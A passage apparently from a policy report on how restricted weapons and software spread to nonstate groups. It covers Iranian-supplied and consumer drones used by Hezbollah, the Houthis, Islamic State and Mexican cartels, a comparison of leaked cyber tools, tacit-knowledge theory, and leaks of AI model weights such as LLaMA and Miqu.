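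Insurgents could also benefit from studying the 13,660 electronic countermeasure devices that the United States had supplied, some of which help protect troops from remotely detonated bombs. Peter Christensen, a former director of the US Army's National Cyber Range, warned that other states would now have both the hardware and the software and could develop ways to defeat it. Bomb-makers might do the same without reading any code, by switching on a captured jammer and testing which of their detonators still worked.

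## Armed drones in the hands of Hezbollah, the Houthis, Islamic State and the cartels

The militants in Iraq who recorded video from American drones in 2009 could watch the footage but could not fly the aircraft. By then Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran helped form in the 1980s, had been flying its own drones for five years. In November 2004 it sent one over the Israeli border on a short surveillance flight. The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis*, a history of Iran's armed allies based on more than 250 interviews, calls Hezbollah the first nonstate group known to have used a drone for military purposes.

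Once, only governments could send an unmanned aircraft to a chosen point. They had to design an autopilot to keep it level and on course, and equip it to determine its position. Today anyone can buy both capabilities. GPS signals are free to use, and in May 2000 the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal. Hobbyists have written autopilot programs and published the source code.

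These groups hardly needed a leak to get drones. Iran gave Hezbollah and Yemen's Houthi movement finished drones, and later designs, parts and training. Islamic State and Mexico's drug cartels used consumer drones, which can do some of what an air force does. Because a state armed Hezbollah and the Houthis, their success is weaker evidence of what armed groups can do alone.

### Hezbollah's first three drones

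Iran supplied Hezbollah with three finished Ababil-T drones. A Lebanese businessman told American diplomats in 2005 that one had crashed after its first flight into Israel. Another had broken down, and Hezbollah needed an Iranian technician because nobody in the group knew how to repair it. That left one usable drone, even though Iran was willing to help.

Hezbollah had more success with a ready-made missile, which its members had to know how to fire but not how to build. On 14 July 2006 it hit an Israeli warship off Beirut with an anti-ship missile from Iran, killing four of the crew. Samaan's *Nonstate Actors and Anti-Access/Area Denial Strategies*, a study for the US Army War College, reports that Israeli intelligence had not known Iran had given Hezbollah such a weapon.

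### From finished weapons to parts

Around 2007 Israel was blockading Gaza, and Western governments were intercepting ships that carried Iranian weapons to Hezbollah. Iran responded by sending more knowledge and fewer weapons. It trained engineers from Hamas, the Palestinian group that controlled Gaza, in courses lasting several months. They went home with blueprints and knew how to buy parts through ordinary trade. Hamas had received Iranian rockets in the 2000s, and around 2012 it began building its own longer-range version. It also made a smaller, shorter-range drone based on the Ababil, which suited a blockaded territory bordering Israel.

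The Houthis advanced faster. In 2004 they were a small insurgent group with rifles and grenade launchers. When they seized Yemen's capital in September 2014, they acquired the government's missiles and many of the soldiers trained to use them. Iran reportedly sent more weapons before Saudi Arabia cut off the ports and airports. The Houthis fired the government's missiles first, switched to Iranian-made ballistic missiles from 2016, and in 2017 began using drones derived from the Ababil against Saudi air defences. By 2024 they had launched more than a thousand drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea and at Israel, some from up to 2,600 kilometres away.

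Complete Iranian weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the items that patrols seized en route to Yemen in the first year of the war, but less than 14 per cent in 2024. Most of the rest in 2024 was components and materials, such as engines, guidance electronics and composites. These shares are a rough guide to how the supply changed, because they cover only what patrols caught, and a single crate of small parts may add many items to the count. But they fit with other evidence, including the Houthis' ability to repair their own drones.

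Export controls only delayed Iran's purchases of drone parts. In 2009 German authorities discovered that Iranian businessmen had bought about sixty drone engines from a German manufacturer by declaring them as jet ski parts. By 2026 a Chinese-made copy of the engine was powering Russian and Iranian attack drones. The United States had imposed sanctions on the Chinese and Iranian firms responsible, with little effect.

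Hezbollah also needed people from outside its original circle of fighters and clerics, and it found some in the Amhaz, a Lebanese clan. In 1998 one member was caught running a group in Canada that bought satellite-navigation equipment and electronics. In 2014 the US Treasury sanctioned a mobile-phone importer owned by another member for acquiring engines and navigation equipment for Hezbollah's drone unit. In 2024 an Israeli airstrike killed a third member, whom Israel described as one of the unit's most important technical specialists. By the early 2020s, according to The Century Foundation, Hezbollah had more than 2,000 drones and had built many of them itself.

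### Groups that Iran trained but did not equip

Some groups received Iranian training but never progressed to making drones. The Fatemiyoun, a force of Afghan Shia fighters, trained at the same sites in Syria as Hezbollah and the Houthis. Iran taught them basic combat and sent them to dangerous fronts, but gave them no advanced weapons instruction and no chance to develop their own production. Separatists in southern Yemen said Iran gave them only limited military support once it saw that they did not share its ideology.

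Iraqi groups such as Kata'eb Hezbollah have launched hundreds of Iranian-designed drones, but they appear not to have built an industry like the Houthis'. Iran can easily smuggle finished weapons across the border to them, so they have had less need to learn to make their own. Iran also keeps close control over these groups.

Even the strongest groups may be limited in which drones they can build and operate. The Shahed-136, the attack drone that Russia uses in Ukraine, was documented in Houthi hands in January 2021. There is still no conclusive evidence that the Houthis have used it, and it is harder to assemble than the drones they do use. Larger drones that carry missiles and circle for hours are harder still to make and operate.

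Samaan concluded in 2020 that the Houthis could not keep up their missile campaign without significant Iranian help, and that such groups would hardly be a major threat without a state sponsor. The Century Foundation argues that Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis have since reached the point where losing one engineer or supplier no longer stops production. Israel said it destroyed more than two thirds of Hezbollah's rockets and drones in 2023 and 2024, and the fall of Syria's government in December 2024 cut an important supply route. Hezbollah still rearmed faster than expected and fared better against Israel in 2026 than many had predicted. This supports the Century Foundation's argument, but Iran was still providing money and technology, so nobody has yet seen how any of these groups would do without Iranian support.

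### Consumer drones in Iraq

Islamic State had no such sponsor. In October 2016, a small drone that the group had rigged with explosives blew up in northern Iraq, killing two Kurdish fighters who were examining it. During the battle for Mosul over the following months, the group used small quadcopters to drop explosives on Iraqi troops. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that on one day about 70 drones had nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

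Conflict Armament Research, which had traced Islamic State's weapons, photographed a commercial quadcopter of this kind in February 2017. The picture appears in the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024). The caption names no group, but the date fits the fighting in Mosul. The UN office found that armed groups obtain drones mainly through commercial channels and that advanced military capabilities remain out of reach for many of them. Few of the governments it consulted had seen groups arm a drone, and surveillance was the most common use.

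Quadcopters let Islamic State see behind enemy lines and bomb parked vehicles, but they flew only short distances and carried too little weight to replace an air force. The group never had anything like the long-range drones that the Houthis built with Iran's help. Its drones killed and delayed Iraqi soldiers, but it still lost Mosul in July 2017.

### Counting the cartels' attacks

Mexican authorities seized an armed consumer drone linked to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel in October 2017, according to the consultancy C/O Futures. It was a 3DR Solo, a model that ran open-source autopilot software. Mexico's defence ministry recorded 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in part of 2023, a total of 605, according to Cámara de Diputados (2023), a document of the lower house of Mexico's Congress.

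Later accounts have misdated the last figure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) assigns the 260 attacks to the first half of 2023, and ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* treats the figure as a minimum for the whole year. The defence secretary gave the figure in August 2023, as CBS News reported at the time in *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023), so it covers about seven and a half months. That is roughly 35 attacks a month, up from 19 a month in 2022.

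| Period | Source | Attacks or incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mexican defence ministry | 5 |
| 2021 | Mexican defence ministry | 107 |
| 2022 | Mexican defence ministry | 233 |
| January to mid-August 2023 | Mexican defence ministry | 260 |
| 2017 to 2024 | Haugstvedt, a researcher | 44 |
| 2021 to 2025 | NCITE, a US research centre | 221 |
| 2020 to 2026 | Sainz, from several counts | more than 1,000 |

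The two academic counts are much lower because researchers can count only attacks that become public, and many hit remote villages that reporters seldom reach. The NCITE study, *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026), also covered only the cartels that the United States lists as terrorist organisations. DroneXL (2026) reports that the 221 incidents killed 77 people. If that is correct, Sainz (2026) is wrong to call all 221 lethal in *Más de mil ataques con drones en México*.

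The trend since 2023 is uncertain. If attacks had continued at 35 a month, there would have been about 1,300 more by September 2026. Sainz's total of more than 1,000 since 2020 implies at least 400 more, so either the attacks slowed or the later records are less complete. The current defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla, said in October 2026 that attacks had fallen, but Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* (2026) notes that he gave neither figures nor dates. Residents of parts of Michoacán state told reporters in 2024 that drone bombings there were almost daily, so the official count may have missed many even when attacks were rising.

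The cartels do not need much accuracy to achieve their aims. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (2026) describes how the Jalisco cartel bombed rural Michoacán to drive out people who supported its rivals, and tens of thousands left. In October 2025 the cartel flew a shop-bought drone with a crude explosive into the guarded compound of the state prosecutor in Tijuana. Nobody died, but the attack showed officials that walls and guards did not protect them. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) reports that two organisations carried out most of the 44 attacks in Haugstvedt's study, with 18 by the Jalisco cartel and 14 by La Familia Michoacana.

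### Instructors, pilots and Ukraine's foreign legion

A beginner can learn from a blueprint how a drone's parts fit together, but not why its engine keeps stalling. Pilots need practice, and they have to change their methods whenever the other side starts using a new jammer. Someone who has flown and repaired drones in a war can find a fault quickly and train others on the equipment they have. Hezbollah lacked this tacit knowledge when it had to wait for an Iranian repairman.

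The Century Foundation studied about forty reported drone-training events from 2010 to 2024. Iranians ran all the training in 2010, and all of it took place in Iran. From 2015, half of the events took place elsewhere, and Hezbollah instructors led or helped lead some of them. Hezbollah could work with Yemenis more easily than Iranian officers could. One Yemeni tribal figure called its team "flexible enough for the Houthis and rigid enough for the Iranians". By 2024 the Houthis were reportedly teaching drone use and manufacture to al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group that does not share their branch of Islam. The fall of Syria's government closed the training sites there, but the people who had trained together had already moved on to Yemen, Iraq and Lebanon.

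Mexican cartels may have tried to get the same kind of experience in Ukraine. In early summer 2025, Mexico's intelligence service warned that Mexican volunteers had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using goggles that show the camera feed. Ukraine's security service opened an investigation and later extended it to Colombians, according to Defense News' *Drug cartel operatives snuck into Ukraine for drone training* (2025).

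The best-known suspect used the alias Águila-7 and enlisted in March 2024 with a false Salvadoran identity, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. The Ukrainian site Mezha adds that he completed a full course in Lviv, where his instructors noticed that he already knew much about transmitters and electronic countermeasures. Investigators thought he had probably belonged to a Mexican special forces unit, some of whose members had founded the Zetas cartel. If they are right, a cartel recruited someone the Mexican state had trained and then sent him to learn from another army.

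The evidence for this infiltration is thin. Kempkey and colleagues trace the story to one French publication, *Intelligence Online*, and much of the other coverage seems to repeat its account. *Crime by Drone* (2025), from the organised crime research group GI-TOC, cites reports of a cartel member sent to Ukraine who planned to use his new skills afterwards. Neither source connects any specific attack in Mexico with someone who trained in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the steep rise in cartel attacks came before these reports, so Ukrainian training cannot explain it. The growth from 5 attacks to 233 in two years shows that a group can learn to drop explosives from a consumer drone without training in a war zone or from a foreign instructor.

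Some of the skill does spread through shared files. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes online communities in which people share combat footage from Ukraine and discuss tactics, and argues that cartels learn from them. A group with money can copy an idea from a video and practise with cheap drones until it works. Practising with a helicopter or a long-range missile is much harder, because each mistake may destroy the only one the group has.

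### Targeting software as a service

A force can get precise weapons without owning all the software, as happened in Libya. In January 2020 a Chinese-designed Wing Loong II drone struck a military academy in Tripoli and killed 26 cadets. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Russia and Egypt backed the Libyan National Army, which was attacking the city. Four years later Italian customs officers found parts for the same type of drone in Libya-bound containers labelled as wind turbine parts.

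The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Commercial Pathways and Proxy Power* argues that arms control focuses too much on hardware of this kind. The drone's missiles need targeting software, which suppliers provide through licences and technical service contracts, sometimes remotely. Customs officers inspecting containers won't see a software update. The article says that such transfers fall outside traditional arms control, which is only partly true because states that follow the Wassenaar lists do control software for listed weapons. However, neither China nor the UAE is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

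A supplier that provides targeting as a service can also withdraw it, whereas the owner of a file cannot take it back once it has been stolen. Libya is weak evidence about what nonstate groups can do alone, because the article does not establish that the Libyan National Army's own crews ran the targeting system, and the force also depended on foreign governments for the aircraft.

Consumer drones come with simpler navigation software. Many hold their position in wind and fly home if they lose contact with the pilot. Buyers may never think of these functions as software.

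### Is anyone outside government using AI guidance?

In 2024 the UN office treated AI on armed groups' drones as a future concern, and reporting since then has given little reason to change that assessment. Brookings wrote in February 2026 that criminal groups still found precise targeting difficult, and it discussed AI navigation only as a prospect, for smuggling drugs by sea. Six months later, Kempkey and colleagues concluded that human skill, not knowledge of AI, had moved from war zones to groups such as the cartels. Public reports have yet to document an attack in which a group without state support used a drone that chose its own target.

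Such groups may also have less use for AI guidance than an army does. AI guidance is useful partly because enemy jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. Fibre-optic drones solve this problem more simply by carrying the pilot's commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind them. Mexican criminals already have such drones, according to GI-TOC. A cartel that bombs a village usually faces no jamming, and a human pilot can find a house without help.

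This could change quickly if target-recognition software became a standard feature of drones. Cartels did not design autopilots, and they would not have to design this software if they could buy drones that included it. Iran could also supply it to its allies, in which case the first use by an armed group would be better evidence of Iran's programme than of the group's own ability.

### How much the restrictions delayed each group

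Hezbollah took about ten years to go from its first drone flight to a dedicated drone base, in 2014. Interceptions probably slowed it, but they also gave it a reason to build its own weapons. The Houthis began using attack drones within three years of taking Yemen's capital, despite a blockade. They had more experienced teachers, and by then Chinese factories were selling many of the parts that Iran once had to get from Europe.

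The blockade of Gaza seems to have worked best. Hamas had a much smaller arsenal and shorter-range drones than Hezbollah or the Houthis. Israel controlled most of what entered Gaza, whereas the Houthis held major ports. Even so, Hamas learned to make rockets and drones, and Israel was close enough to hit with short-range weapons.

Restrictions barely delayed the groups that used consumer drones. Mexico's Congress noted that some drones cost less than 700 pesos, about $40, and that anyone could order industrial models online. Sellers cannot easily tell a cartel's buyer from a farmer or a wedding photographer. In early 2017 the Chinese manufacturer DJI set its software to prevent flights over parts of Iraq and Syria, but such a block works only if users do not bypass it. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that NCITE's researchers want the authorities to look for where cartels depend on commercial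 suppliers, logistics and technical experts, since shooting down drones does not stop a group from buying more.

Defences can still make the drones less useful. Rebels in Myanmar used commercial drones and home-made fixed-wing aircraft to attack the army's fortified bases, with unprecedented success. According to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), the army then got help from China and Russia, deployed countermeasures and improved its own use of drones. This reduced the rebels' advantage without ending it, and both sides have since turned to FPV and fibre-optic drones.

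## Why some software spread and some did not

Criminals were using the NSA's exploits within two days of their publication, while the Houthis took about three years to produce attack drones with Iranian help. No nonstate actor is known to have reused Stuxnet's sabotage code in sixteen years. Times in the table below run from the day outsiders could first get a copy, or from the earliest date on record.

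| Software | Route out | What a user needed | Who supplied the missing skill | Time to first known nonstate use | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's Windows exploits | Unexplained leak, then publication | A payload and unpatched machines | NSA programmers, through FuzzBunch and its notes | 2 days | Ransomware and secret mining; state hackers did the costliest damage |
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | Theft, then publication | A website from which to attack visitors | Operators of exploit kits | Days | Infections through web pages, never counted |
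| CIA's Hive | Insider, then publication | A separate way into each machine | The attackers themselves | About 5 years, by attackers nobody has identified | None documented |
| Coruna | Private deals | Fake websites, a payload, outdated iPhones | The makers, perhaps also a seller | 10 months after Google first saw it | Cryptocurrency theft, total unknown |
| DarkSword | Sale, then an accidental posting | Websites or advertisements, outdated iPhones | The makers | About 5 months at most | Stolen passwords and wallets, total unknown |
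| Cobalt Strike | Cracked copies | A rented server and a way into a network | The seller, through its manual | Unknown; common by 2020 | Ransomware, including the attack on Ireland's hospitals |
| Stuxnet's shortcut exploit | Spread beyond its target | Ordinary Windows computers | Criminals who already wrote worms | Under 2 months | Attacks on millions of computers |
| Stuxnet's sabotage payload | Spread beyond its target | A plant like Natanz | Nobody | None in 16 years | None outside Natanz |
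| Khan network's weapon designs | Copying and sale by partners | Fissile material and a weapons industry | Nobody, though Libya bought machines and know-how | None known | None known |
| Aum Shinrikyo's modelling software | Purchase | Experienced chemists | The sect's own graduates | Bought weeks before the subway attack | None traced to the software |
| Black Hawks and their software | Capture | Pilots, mechanics, spare parts | Former Afghan air force staff | Weeks, by a group already in government | A crash that killed three crew |
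| Iranian drone designs | Gift from a state | Engines, electronics, workshops | Iranian and Hezbollah instructors | About 3 years for the Houthis | Attacks on ships, Saudi Arabia and Israel |
| Consumer drones | Ordinary sale | Explosives and practice | Autopilot programmers | No leak needed; armed by 2016 | Hundreds of attacks in Mexico |
| ARTEX | Free release | Access to an AI model | The developer and the model | Weeks | Data on about 67,000 people in South Korea |

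The last three rows are not leaks, but they are useful for comparison because nobody was trying to keep the software from the people who used it.

### Where each barrier held

Whether the software in the table spread depended more on what it had to run on or attack than on anything else. Criminals were using exploits for Windows and iPhones within days or months, but none used the program built for one plant. The best evidence comes from comparing parts of the same leak. Stuxnet's shortcut exploit and sabotage payload became available at the same time and with the same publicity, but criminals reused only the exploit. In the Shadow Brokers' release, the exploits for Windows file sharing caused outbreaks, but those for old Solaris machines did not.

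Tying software to hardware stops a group only if the group cannot get the hardware. Attackers who use exploits don't need to obtain the target hardware, because their code runs on the victims' own machines. The Taliban captured the helicopters with the software inside them, so coupling was no obstacle at first, and their difficulties came from upkeep. A drone's autopilot is also tied to its aircraft, but a cartel can buy the aircraft for less than the price of a rifle. Of these cases, only Stuxnet's payload required machinery that was out of reach, and an attacker could in principle have adapted even that code to another plant.

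The integration barrier mostly delayed use. In the Hacking Team leak, criminals used the Flash exploit within days, but the code for hiding in firmware, which needed adapting, did not appear in a known attack until five years later. There were also delays of three years for the Houthis and five for Hive. The barrier may have prevented use altogether for Stuxnet's payload and the nuclear designs, but nobody knows of a private group that had either and seriously tried to use it.

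Maintenance problems reduced the Taliban's fleet but did not ground it. Legal barriers were more effective before a copy leaked than afterwards. Aum Shinrikyo lost some purchases because sellers were suspicious. Court orders against users of Cobalt Strike could take away their servers but not their copies of the software.

Finished products spread fastest among the attack tools. New users of FuzzBunch, Coruna and Cobalt Strike did not have to do the hardest programming themselves. The table cannot show how much of the speed was due to packaging, because most of the well-packaged tools also targeted common machines. Packaging helps most when little work remains for the buyer. The Khan network offered Libya a nearly complete package, but Libya still enriched no uranium.

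### Skills that the files do not contain

Tacit knowledge, an idea MacKenzie and Spinardi applied to nuclear weapons in 1995, explains why the same kind of leak can be far more useful to one group than to another. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie tests the idea against the history of states that tried to copy a bomb. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the first American plutonium weapon from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its own, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had needed to build the original. Britain had sent scientists to that project, yet took five years and ended up with a different design.

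The United States had similar trouble at home. When it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, staff with the right clearance could read the first laboratory's diagrams and data. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, partly because it had chosen to try new designs instead of copying proven ones. But reading the documents had not taught its staff to judge which new ideas would work.

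MacKenzie and Spinardi also asked designers about the software they used. By the 1980s, American weapons-design programs had between 100,000 and a million lines of code. One designer said the programs accounted for at most 95 per cent of the physical phenomena and sometimes only half. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful, largely by learning from senior colleagues which results to trust. Another designer had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up. Someone who stole the programs would still lack the judgement to know which results to trust.

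Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence has weaknesses, most of which they point out themselves. Most of the states also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so the years they took do not measure design work alone. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say that software could not replace experience. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi added that nothing they found ruled out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

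Manufacturers can build skill into a product, and this is the most important qualification for leaked software. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Today a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to use it. The makers of FuzzBunch and Cobalt Strike similarly built skill into tools for breaking into networks.

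When a product did not come with the skill to use it, groups got that skill elsewhere. The Taliban hired members of the defeated Afghan air force, the Houthis learned from instructors, and the cartels seem to have learned largely by practising. None of these routes was easy for a group that wanted to reuse Stuxnet's payload, because the people who understood it worked for the governments that made it, and practising would have required a test plant.

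Buying equipment does not always make up for a lack of skill. According to MacKenzie, Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War had money, foreign machinery and computer programs relevant to weapons, and still had no weapon after about fifteen years. Israel had bombed its reactor, but inspectors also found that the programme had too few skilled people. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower", which delays a project without stopping it. That describes Hive and the Houthis' drones well.

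These studies concern states, but the argument applies more strongly to a small group attempting the same task, because the group has fewer people to learn from. Small groups usually attempt easier tasks, however. Aum Shinrikyo is the main exception here, and its biological programme failed for the reason the theory gives.

Outsiders can also learn from a success without getting any files. MacKenzie notes that Britain's first test, in 1952, helped persuade the French that the bomb was not only for superpowers. Stuxnet likewise showed that code could damage machinery, and governments kept attacking industrial equipment afterwards. Pro-Russian activists also targeted such equipment, through control screens with weak passwords.

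### Matching a weapon or merely using it

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli attribute China's trouble imitating American stealth fighters to the growing complexity of weapons. Imitation was easier before the First World War, when Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*.

In War on the Rocks, they apply the argument to software. A modern fighter's programs run to millions of lines, so even an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines causes serious trouble. Each million lines would contain 5,900 defects, any of which might undermine a mission. Finding the defects takes years of testing, and they see no shortcut.

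But someone who copies finished code also gets the corrections. The defects are a problem for a rival who must write equivalent software for a different aircraft, which nobody in the table was trying to do. Coruna's makers had dealt with its complexity before thieves got it. Complexity became a problem when users changed the code, as in one group's faulty attempt to extend DarkSword to newer phones.

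The thesis is about competition between great powers, as the title of Gady's (2019) interview, *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, shows. It has little bearing on groups that only want to use what they have captured, but it applies better to groups that want to manufacture weapons, such as the Houthis, whose confirmed attacks have involved drones simpler than the Shahed-136.

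### How quickly attack code expires

In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, argues that attack code loses its power to do harm much sooner than other weapons. Smeets says the speed depends on the flaw, the access it gives, the payload, and who is attacking and defending. Smeets concludes that this short life favours great powers.

Patch release dates are a poor guide to when the exploits in the table expired. Criminals were still using EternalBlue, Coruna and Stuxnet's shortcut exploit long after the software's makers had patched the flaws. Smeets's point about defenders explains these cases better, because an exploit's usefulness depends on how many people have installed the fix.

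The attacker's aim matters just as much. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says he considers untargeted hacking easy enough to learn in one course, and targeted hacking hard. He compares them to two ways of stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can smash the window of a parked car on a quiet street, but taking the bag from one particular car while it is moving, at exactly two o'clock, requires planning, information and help.

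This is why Coruna was still useful to thieves after it had become much less useful to spies. A great power may benefit when exploits expire because it can afford new ones, but criminals can then use its old ones. Expiry is a weaker barrier for criminals than for the states Smeets mainly studies.

Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Warfare*, argue that writers on how cyberweapons expire focus too narrowly on one component. An attacker who still controls the infrastructure behind a weapon can replace the part that a patch has disabled. The criminals who worked with DarkSword seem to have done some of this, since the GhostWave kit reuses DarkSword's loader to attack phones patched against DarkSword. But they still needed new exploits. Payloads are easier to replace, which may be why they changed more often.

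*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (2018) explains that attackers can also make a tool last longer by hiding it. Buckeye's sparing use of DoublePulsar before the leak is consistent with this approach.

Malware also loses the element of surprise over time. Smeets points out that if Iranian engineers saw centrifuges failing today, they would immediately suspect a cyberattack. Stuxnet relied on the engineers blaming their own equipment, so an exact copy of its payload would probably do less damage at an identical plant than the original did.

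In the same interview he divides a military hacking force's capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He ranks people first and thinks exploits may matter least. The criminals who used leaked code fastest already had the other elements or could rent them. Yet he agrees that WannaCry and NotPetya would probably have spread much less without the leaked American tools. An exploit for a flaw in almost every office computer is unusually valuable.

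### Whose work the software was made for

*War Upon the Map* (Lindsay, 2006) studied FalconView, a digital map program that grew out of efforts by F-16 users in the US Air National Guard to automate their planning and later became standard across the American military. Lindsay notes that people can copy such software perfectly for almost nothing, but that designing it well requires close knowledge of how people will use it, much of which is tacit.

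Lindsay did not study theft, but if the argument also applies to stolen software, restricted software will probably be most useful to outsiders whose work resembles that of its intended users. Cobalt Strike suited ransomware gangs because security testers and intruders do nearly the same things inside a network, but few gangs do the kind of spying for which the CIA built its tool to listen through televisions.

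FalconView also shows that users can be inventors. The people who replaced Coruna's payload probably knew more about emptying cryptocurrency wallets than its makers did. But FalconView's users were American military personnel with computers, education and a large organisation around them, so their success does not show that an isolated group could adapt whatever software it found.

RAND's *Network Technologies for Networked Terrorists* (2007) is the only work considered here that directly concerns nonstate groups. It treats weapons as one part of an operation that also depends on recruitment, information, planning and logistics. It divides groups into those that specialise in a technology, those that want variety and those that take what is available. By this division, Aum Shinrikyo was a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, Hezbollah built up a variety of technologies, and the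 pro-Russian activists are opportunists. An opportunist will quickly adopt a leaked tool that fits its existing work and will ignore one that needs a year of preparation.

RAND also thought security forces would gain more from exploiting terrorists' use of communications technology than from trying to deny them the technology. The ARTEX case gives this some support outside terrorism, because investigators learned a good deal from the files its users had left exposed.

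### What is missing from the record

The table omits thefts that nobody has discovered, and the known cases suggest there are some. Peter Williams sold exploit components for three years, and antivirus companies missed an early version of Stuxnet for six years. The times to first use are therefore upper limits, since a criminal may, for example, have used Coruna before Google noticed it.

Researchers also see some attacks more clearly than others. Smeets says that Western security companies know most about their own clients' networks and may be reluctant to publish on operations by Western governments. Attacks by criminals who demand a ransom are also easier to notice than spying, which is meant to stay hidden. So the record is fullest for crimes against organisations that can afford security companies. Failed attempts leave even less evidence, because a gang that downloads a CIA manual and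 gives up on it after a month has no reason to tell anyone.

The famous cases became famous largely because harm followed, so the share of rows that end in harm is not a reliable guide to the average leak. That share also depends on how the rows are chosen, since listing every exploit in the Shadow Brokers' release separately would add many rows that end in "none known". Comparisons within one leak are less biased, because the parts that did harm and those that did not became public together. But there are few such comparisons, and the newest cases have had little time to develop. DarkSword's code, for example, reached GitHub only in March 2026.

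The absence of an attack can also mean that nobody wanted to carry one out. Most criminals have no use for a damaged centrifuge or a nuclear weapon. The best test of a barrier is a group that wanted the result and tried to get it, such as Aum Shinrikyo with its toxin or the activists who targeted water plants, but neither was working from leaked weapon software. The evidence that barriers delayed use is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevented it, since in the cases of delay investigators can point to someone who eventually succeeded.

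## AI models that have leaked, been stolen or been copied

The leaks that spread fastest were finished products for common machines, as was the first well-known leak of an AI model. In October 2022 NovelAI, a subscription service, launched a program that drew anime-style pictures from written descriptions. Three days later an intruder broke into the company's code repositories and copied the source code and the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Within a day anyone could download them from a file-sharing network.

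NovelAI had built its model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose developers had published the weights that August. Hobbyists already had free programs for running Stable Diffusion on a gaming computer, and they soon adapted these to run the leaked model. They also blended its weights with those of other models and shared the results, often without admitting the source. NovelAI lost exclusive control of the model but stayed in business and later released better ones. Any harm done with the leaked model is hard to separate from harm done with similar free models.

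### LLaMA on home computers

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and sent the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan for downloading them over a file-sharing network. Meta had given the weights to many people and never publicly identified the leaker. It got websites to remove some copies, but the file-sharing network had no central server to shut down.

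Most home computers could not run even the smallest model at first. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards could hold. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits per weight the same model needs about 3.5 gigabytes, plus some working memory.

On 10 March, a week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the quantised model on a MacBook without a separate graphics card. Within days, other volunteers had it running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer that costs less than $100. The model answered at a readable speed on a laptop, but the Raspberry Pi needed about ten seconds for each word fragment, which was too slow for practical use.

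The leaked model could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University, who had obtained LLaMA legitimately, showed how to fix this. They had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA on them, for less than $600 in all. They called the result Alpaca. Volunteers repeated the method with the leaked weights, some of them on a single gaming graphics card.

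Volunteers overcame hardware coupling and the integration barrier in about two weeks, but only for a small model far weaker than the best of its day. Many of them already knew how to compress a model or train it further, and they shared their work publicly, so a gang without those skills could download llama.cpp.

No large fraud or cyberattack has been publicly traced to the leaked LLaMA files. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, warned Meta in a letter that the leak could lead to spam, fraud, malware and harassment. The same month The Washington Post reported that people were building sexual chatbots on LLaMA, some of which acted out scenes of abuse.

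Criminals had alternatives to the leaked LLaMA model. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to fraudsters from 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, which volunteer researchers had published for free two years earlier. Investigators could also easily have missed a fraud that used LLaMA, because it is seldom possible to tell from a text which model wrote it. Meta made the leak largely irrelevant on 18 July 2023, four and a half months later, when it released Llama 2 for the public, including most businesses, to download.

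### A customer's employee and a Mistral model

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. It did unusually well in hobbyists' tests, and people began to suspect it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2.

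Mistral could presumably trace the copy through the watermark, but it didn't try hard to remove the copy. Mensch commented on the page, suggesting that the uploader consider giving credit. Volunteers converted the weights back to a higher-precision format and blended them with other models. The conversion made further training easier but could not restore the detail lost in quantisation. No public report connects Miqu with any harm, and Mistral released stronger models within weeks.

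As with Cobalt Strike, the company could choose its customers but could not stop one of them from passing a copy on.

### Theft since then

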